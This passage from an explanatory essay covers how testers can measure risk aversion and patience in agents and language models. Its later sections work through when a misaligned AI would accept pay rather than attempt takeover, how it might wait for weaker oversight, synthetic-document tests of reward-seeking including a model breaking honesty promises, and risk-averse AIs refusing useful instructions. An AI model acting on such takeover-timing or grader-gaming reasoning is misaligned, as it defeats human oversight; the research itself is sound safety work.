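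However, the separation can give an agent a preference for learning outcomes early or late, and Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) point out in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* that this preference can confound it. Take an agent with s = 0.5, a = −1 and γ = 1 that will receive 100 now and either 50 or 150 later. If it learns the later amount only when that payment arrives, it values the plan at 348. If it learns the amount before the first payment, it values the plan at 367, even though it can't use the information. Such an agent might choose an option just because it reveals the outcome sooner. The tester can prevent this by revealing the results at the same time in every option, as Andreoni and Sprenger did with their dice.

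### Narrowing down the pairs

To see how many choices it takes to estimate both γ and the CVaR level, suppose a tester considers three values of each, which makes nine candidate pairs. The tester first offers the original choice between the coin and a sure reward of 60 three steps later.

| | Level 0.5: coin worth 0 | Level 0.8: coin worth 37.5 | Level 1: coin worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8: delayed 60 worth 30.7 | waits | flips | flips |
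| γ = 0.9: delayed 60 worth 43.7 | waits | waits | flips |
| γ = 0.95: delayed 60 worth 51.4 | waits | waits | waits |

If the agent waits, six candidates remain. The tester should next make an offer for which those six predict different choices. Lowering the delayed payment from 60 to 40 divides them evenly, because the three at level 0.5 predict that the agent will still wait and the other three predict that it won't.

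If the agent flips the coin, the remaining candidates are γ = 0.9 at level 0.8, and γ = 0.95 at levels 0.8 and 1. Two of the coin-flip variants can separate these. If the agent prefers a sure 45 to the coin when both are available now, its level is 0.8. If it then prefers a sure 50 now to the later 60, its γ is 0.9.

Without a short list, a choice to wait leaves two unknowns, γ and the CVaR level α, in the earlier inequality, 60γ³ > 100 − 50/α for α above 0.5. If the tester adjusts the payments until the agent is indifferent, the possible pairs of γ and α lie on a curve. An agent that is indifferent between the coin and the later 60 could be risk-neutral with γ = 0.941, at level 0.8 with γ = 0.855, or at level 0.6 with γ = 0.65. A second point of indifference identifies the pair. If the agent is also indifferent between a sure 37.5 now and the later 60, γ is 0.855 and the level is 0.8.

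### Choosing environments in which candidates disagree

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) turns this kind of elimination into a general method. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent tries to keep costs low, and the observer tries to identify the cost of each state, the risk measure and the discount factor together. The risk measure is a weighted average of CVaR at different levels, and the agent applies it step by step. In each round, the observer sets the probability that each action leads to each state, and the agent responds with its best policy.

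Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates, there is an environment in which no policy is best for both. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are at least three states and two actions.
- Each candidate assigns a different cost to every state, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The risk measure puts only a bounded weight on the very worst outcomes, which excludes agents that consider the worst case alone.

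To identify the agent, the observer also needs a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, and must see the agent's whole policy.

Three different costs are needed because, with only two, every agent minimises the chance of the higher one, however cautious it is. A tester who built every gamble from immediate payoffs of 100 and 0 would have the same problem. Apart from ties, any agent would rank these gambles by the chance of winning 100, so comparing them would reveal nothing about its risk aversion.

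After each round, the observer updates its confidence in each candidate in proportion to

e^(−k × total regret)

A candidate's regret is how much worse the agent's choices were than the best available ones, measured under that candidate. Regret is zero under the true candidate, so its share of the confidence grows. The constant k sets how fast the other candidates' shares shrink. The observer then looks for an environment where the best choices under each leading candidate have the most regret under the others.

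Cheng and colleagues prove that random environments also identify the agent eventually, but this can be slow. In their one-period simulation with 36 candidates, three states and two actions, random environments took up to 5,000 rounds, and chosen ones took far fewer. Another simulation used 36 candidates that also differed in their discount factor (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6). Learning took longer than in the one-period version, but choosing the environments was again much faster than drawing them at random. A larger k also speeds up learning, at the risk of settling on the wrong candidate.

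The method is less reliable when the candidates don't include the agent's true parameters. In one simulation, the candidates were 21 evenly spaced CVaR levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent's true level was 0.24, midway between two of them. The observer eventually settled on the closest candidate when the environments were chosen, but failed to settle when they were random.

An error of 0.02 in the CVaR level hardly matters, but a list of only γ values and CVaR levels omits an agent that avoids actions because its training data cover them poorly. The method could then give high confidence to a cautious or patient candidate that happens to make similar choices. A tester can guard against this by holding back some offers and checking whether the selected candidate predicts the agent's responses to them.

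The method also assumes that the agent finds the best policy in every new environment. A trained network may not, and the method would then treat its mistakes as evidence about its preferences.

### When the agent's rewards are unknown

Cheng and colleagues can identify so much because their observer has a list of candidates and controls the environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) covers a harder case, in which the observer sees behaviour in one fixed environment and the rewards could be anything. It deals only with discounting, not risk aversion.

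In one of their examples, an agent discounts rewards with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t). It can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. It can also go home for 0, either at the start or after buying. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

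The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this reversal. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it never buys the membership. An observer who sees an agent go home without buying could easily conclude that it places little value on the benefits of exercise, although all three agents value them equally.

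Conversely, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider agents that choose better actions more often but not always. They prove that in almost any environment where episodes must end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under another. The only exception is when both discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away. More data from the same environment does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. An observer of a hyperbolic discounter therefore cannot reliably predict what an agent with the same rewards but exponential discounting would do.

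Knowing more about the form of the rewards can help. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, study an investor who divides wealth between spending, a bond and a risky stock. They give conditions under which the investor's best plan reveals both utility and discounting, even if the discounting isn't exponential. In their model, utility can depend only on spending and final wealth, which rules out many of the alternatives that Skalse and Abate allow. Randomness may also help, because earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that infinitely many utility functions can produce the same pattern of spending when nothing is random.

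A tester who sets the payoffs may still not know what the agent has learned to value. Suppose an agent turns down a sure 50 now for a sure 60 at step three. It could value only those payments and have γ = 0.95, so that waiting is worth 51.4. Or it could have γ = 0.8 and also value each of the three steps of waiting at 8.5, perhaps because training rewarded it for staying in that part of the environment. Waiting is then worth 51.5. The agent would choose to wait in both cases, so repeating the offer would not help the tester distinguish them.

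The tester can tell the two agents apart by removing the 60 and offering a choice between 10 now and three steps of waiting that end with nothing. The patient agent takes the 10, while the other agent waits because the waiting alone is worth 20.7 to it.

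## Applying the tests to language models

Language models first learn to predict text, then learn to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Some now act as agents that spend money or negotiate for their users. When one turns down a risky offer, a tester usually can't look up its CVaR level or discount factor, because the developers never set one for choices of this kind.

There are exceptions. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model that takes a target risk level as an input, and describes an earlier method that trains a model at one fixed CVaR level. But the earlier method applies CVaR to the rewards for the model's answers, to make harmful answers rarer. A tester can't use that CVaR level to predict how the model will respond to an offer of money.

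The choices are also often hypothetical. One test item in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tells the model to assume it is an artificial agent with $70,000 in the bank, and that its creators are offering it a choice of gambles as a prize. The model receives no money, whichever gamble it picks. Delay is even harder to make real, since a model that says it prefers $60 in three years to $50 today doesn't have to wait.

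### Risk attitudes in twelve models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models by having them choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected annual return between 2% and 18% and a spread between 10% and 55%, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Seven of the models have public weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores from which the model picks its letter. For the other five, which include GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked each question 20 times and counted the answers.

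They then fitted each model's choices with a formula close to the mean-minus-variance measure:

value = mean return − k × (mean return² + spread²)

A larger k means stronger risk aversion. All twelve models tested as risk-averse, with k ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, both small models.

To see what the difference means, suppose a model must choose between a 6% return with a spread of 10% and a 10% return with a spread of 30%. The estimates imply these values.

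| Model and prompt | k | 6% return, spread 10% | 10% return, spread 30% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, main prompt | 0.0031 | 5.6 | 6.9 | riskier |
| Ministral-3-8B, main prompt | 0.0114 | 4.5 | −1.4 | safer |
| Ministral-3-8B, terser prompt | 0.0043 | 5.4 | 5.7 | riskier |
| Ministral-3-8B, reasoning first | 0.0065 | 5.1 | 3.5 | safer |

The terser prompt has the same numbers but fewer words, yet it changes the predicted choice. It also cut k for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, k fell in two and rose in the other two.

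The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. The researchers showed pairs of portfolios to the seven open models in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower spread, the models always picked it. When the choice involved a trade-off, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, whichever portfolio was there. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standard. A switching point lies where two offers are about equally good, so position bias is strongest where it does the most harm to the test. Each pair of offers should therefore appear in both orders.

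Newer models may be easier to measure in one respect. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that most frontier models switch abruptly from one option to the other as the offer changes, so a single switching point describes their choices well. The benchmark also records whether a model goes from risk-averse to risk-seeking when the subject changes, so a switching point for money may not predict how the model will handle, say, medical risks.

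How a model learns the odds is another variable. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models on gambles that either stated the odds or let the model learn them from experience, and they report that reasoning and conversational models differed. The portfolio menus always state the odds, but a model working as an agent often has to discover them.

### Where a model's caution comes from

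Ordinary safety training may be one source of risk aversion in language models. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with 2–8% less appetite for risk, and the added caution persisted under prompts meant to counter it. A model can therefore refuse a gamble because safety training unintentionally made its financial decisions more cautious.

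Developers can also set how cautious a model is on purpose. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to move models towards chosen utility functions. Further training worked, but the effects of instructions and examples in the prompt largely failed to carry over to new questions. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B towards k = 0.0001 and another towards k = 0.0045, and on new menus they measured 0.00009 and 0.0046.

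With that precision, a tester could make the cautious copies needed to calibrate the timing test, but these experiments did not produce copies with known levels of patience.

### Risk without delay

Buchanan and Foster offered only one-year portfolios, so their results contain no information about patience. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* likewise uses lotteries and a questionnaire about risk-taking. The study of temporal preference concepts mentioned at the start instead describes each option only by its reward and delay. Combining results from the two kinds of study would be unreliable, because a model's answers change with the prompt. A tester who wants to measure both risk aversion and patience should vary delay and the spread of outcomes separately within one set of prompts, on the same model.

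The coin game of Jarne Ornia and colleagues comes closer because it kept the gamble the same and changed the number of rounds. But a longer game gives the model more future reward to protect, which is different from making it wait longer for a given payment.

One result suggests that training models to be risk-averse can also change how they weigh short-term against later reward. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* trained four models on descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Afterwards, all four showed a stronger preference for short-term reward on a standard set of questions. This was the largest consistent side effect, and changes in power-seeking were modest.

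The models may now discount delayed rewards more, or they may treat the later reward as less certain. Repeating the questions with both rewards guaranteed would help separate these explanations, provided the models treat the guaranteed rewards as certain.

### Paying cautious models not to rebel

Some researchers want to make models risk-averse as a safeguard. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) are concerned about misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers did not intend and might try to escape human control. Developers could pay such an AI to cooperate. But if it is risk-neutral and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe, whereas a risk-averse AI would accept far less.

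The proposal is to train AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion, which is the exponential utility behind entropic risk. Applied to wealth w in dollars, it is

utility = 1 − e^(−βw)

Wealth here means what the AI owns plus its future pay, with each payment discounted for its delay. With β = 0.01, utility is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $400, and it never exceeds 1.

Suppose that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Even the whole universe has a utility of only 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Suppose also that the AI sees just a 51% chance that the developers will pay the promised sum x. It cooperates if

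0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is just enough. It is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year.

The size of the offer depends on the AI's patience as well as its risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that is hard to judge at first, such as AI safety research. A payment five years away would have to be about $633 at a discount rate of 10% and about $1,460 at 30%, so a developer who measured only the AI's risk aversion could easily offer too little.

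An AI can be too risk-averse to cooperate. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With β = 0.01 it cooperates, but a much more risk-averse AI would steal. There is more room for risk aversion to be lower. With β = 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable if the AI is very capable.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that no payment would be enough for a very powerful AI if it were surer of winning than of being paid. But they argue that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that these AIs will have reason to doubt their chances of winning, because an apparent opportunity might be a test. Developers could pay these weaker AIs to reveal their goals or to help make later AIs safe.

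A capable AI might also reason about its preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of everything, and abandon it. The reply is that exponential utility avoids the inconsistencies that usually give an agent grounds to change its preferences. If an agent with exponential utility refuses each of several independent gambles, it also refuses them as a set. A CVaR agent, by contrast, may refuse one coin flip but accept twenty.

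In the example, an outsider trying to hire the AI away cannot outbid the developers' $394, however much it offers, if the AI thinks the outsider is at most 50% likely to keep its promise.

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a bigger problem with risk-averse AIs that care directly about human welfare. Such an AI might refuse a useful instruction because it slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Paying the AI helps if it expects to be able to spend the money on reducing the harm from the catastrophe. But if an instruction multiplies a tiny risk by a thousand, the AI would comply only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it would be paid and could spend the money. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

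### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can't offer a universe as a prize in training, so they would have to train on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question offered a choice between a cautious option, called "Cooperate", and a riskier one that was better on average.

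| Training | Cautious choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of cautious answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions that have tied best options | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| No retraining, but an adjustment to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in two other model families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that caution carries over substantially, but not reliably enough to serve as a safeguard. Even after the best training, the model did not choose the cautious option about three times in ten.

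The 2% does not contradict the portfolio study, in which Qwen3-8B was also risk-averse. A mildly risk-averse model still takes a gamble if the prize is large enough, and the test counts only a strong form of caution as correct. Knowing that a model is risk-averse is therefore not enough to predict whether it will refuse a particular gamble.

Training on small gambles also teaches little risk aversion, because exponential utility is almost risk-neutral at low stakes. With β = 0.01, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $4.88, whereas an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth only $38.

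A model that stays cautious when the stakes change may become less cautious when the format of the decision changes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods on decisions in other formats, such as a choice buried in a longer piece of work. Two Qwen models trained with these methods made the target choice only 46–57% of the time, compared with 90% and 95% for the best character-trained versions. On two of Google's Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When the models had to divide a budget freely instead of picking from a menu, those trained with the older methods often put all of it on the gamble.

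### Safe pay or better odds

A misaligned model that passes up a chance to rebel may prefer its safe pay, as Thornley and MacAskill hope, or it may be waiting until rebellion is more likely to succeed. In their wage example, the model faces the same odds at every moment, so waiting cannot improve its chances. In practice the odds may change, for instance if people give the model more responsibility or watch it less.

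The following numbers are invented for illustration. Every year, a model either works for pay or tries to take over, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. The model assigns a 95% probability to the developers paying what they promised, which has a present value of $1,000. A successful takeover is worth $1 trillion, and an attempt today has a 50% chance of success.

A cautious model with β = 0.01 assigns a value of 0.95 to working and 0.5 to a takeover today, so it chooses to work. The $1,000 has almost no effect on a patient, risk-neutral model with γ = 0.95 per year, which chooses based on the discounted chance of success. The table shows that discounted chance for each year in which the model could act, first with a fixed probability of success and then with one that rises by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 90%.

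| Year of the attempt | Discounted chance, odds fixed at 50% | Discounted chance, odds rising to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 69.6% |

With fixed odds, the patient model rebels immediately, because it loses value by postponing a gamble that stays the same. If a model that believes the odds are fixed keeps working, patience is not the reason. With rising odds, the patient model works for four years and then rebels. Until then, it behaves like the cautious model, which keeps working even when the odds reach 90% because its pay is more certain.

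When the prize is very large, however, strong risk aversion can make a model wait longer than patience does. Suppose the odds stay at 50% for twenty years and then jump to 97%. The patient model rebels now, because it values a 97% chance in twenty years only as much as a 35% chance today. The cautious model works for twenty years and then rebels, because 97% is better than 95%. Discounting hardly affects the cautious model's choice. Even at γ = 0.8, a trillion dollars in twenty years is worth about $11.5 billion now, and the utility of that amount is still almost exactly 1.

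A weak AI that expects to become much stronger has a reason to turn down any deal that would make it give up a better opportunity later, which complicates the plan to make deals with weaker AIs first. But an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it soon can't count on better odds later, so it has more reason to accept.

Offering to pay models for revealing misaligned goals would distinguish the cautious model from the patient one in the table with rising odds. If revealing its goals ended any chance of a takeover, the cautious model would accept $1,000 to reveal them, while the patient model would stay silent. But silence could also mean that a model has no misaligned goals to reveal.

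### Changing what a model believes about the odds

Since the choice depends on what the model expects, a tester could change those expectations and see whether it still refuses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, developed for a different question, which was whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader rewards. These usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal which one the model is following.

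1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model could complete its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

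Training on documents has an advantage over stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. Each set of documents has to cover both parties. In early trials with documents about only one party, models assumed the others agreed with it, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom they were trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that their approach could measure other dispositions, but their experiments vary only who prefers what, so applying it to timing and odds would be new. Instead of a takeover, the opportunity could be a forbidden shortcut in a simulated coding task, with a chance of escaping detection that either stays the same or improves after a known date. With the numbers from the illustration, the models should behave as follows today.

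| What the copy believes about its chance of success | Cautious model | Patient model | Model that doesn't want to break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% now and later | declines | attempts | declines |
| 50% now, 90% in four years | declines | declines | declines |
| 99% now and later | attempts | attempts | declines |

Comparing a model's choices under the first two beliefs identifies the patient model, because it is the only one that chooses differently between them. The third belief is needed to tell a cautious model from a well-behaved one, since both decline under the first two.

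The tester can then vary the date while keeping the later odds at 90%. A risk-neutral model with γ = 0.95 would wait up to eleven years for that improvement, and one with γ = 0.9 only five. If the tester has ruled out caution, the longest delay a copy will accept therefore measures its patience.

Beliefs about changing odds may be harder to instil. Højmark and colleagues argue that a trained model already has clear concepts of its grader, user and developer, but it has no such concept of a timetable of changing odds. Even in their experiments, models in some tasks often failed to recall what they had learned. A tester should therefore ask each copy what it thinks the odds are, now and later, before interpreting its choices.

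Changing the model's belief about the future must also leave its belief about the present unchanged. A model that learns checks will weaken in four years may infer that they are already weak and attempt the shortcut today for that reason. The documents for the first two copies should give the same evidence about today's odds. They also shouldn't describe AIs that wait for better odds, because the model might simply imitate them.

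Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. The four kinds of known agent that calibrate the timing test could provide the same check here. If the copies of a model trained only for caution changed their choice when the later odds improved, the documents would be changing more than the intended belief.
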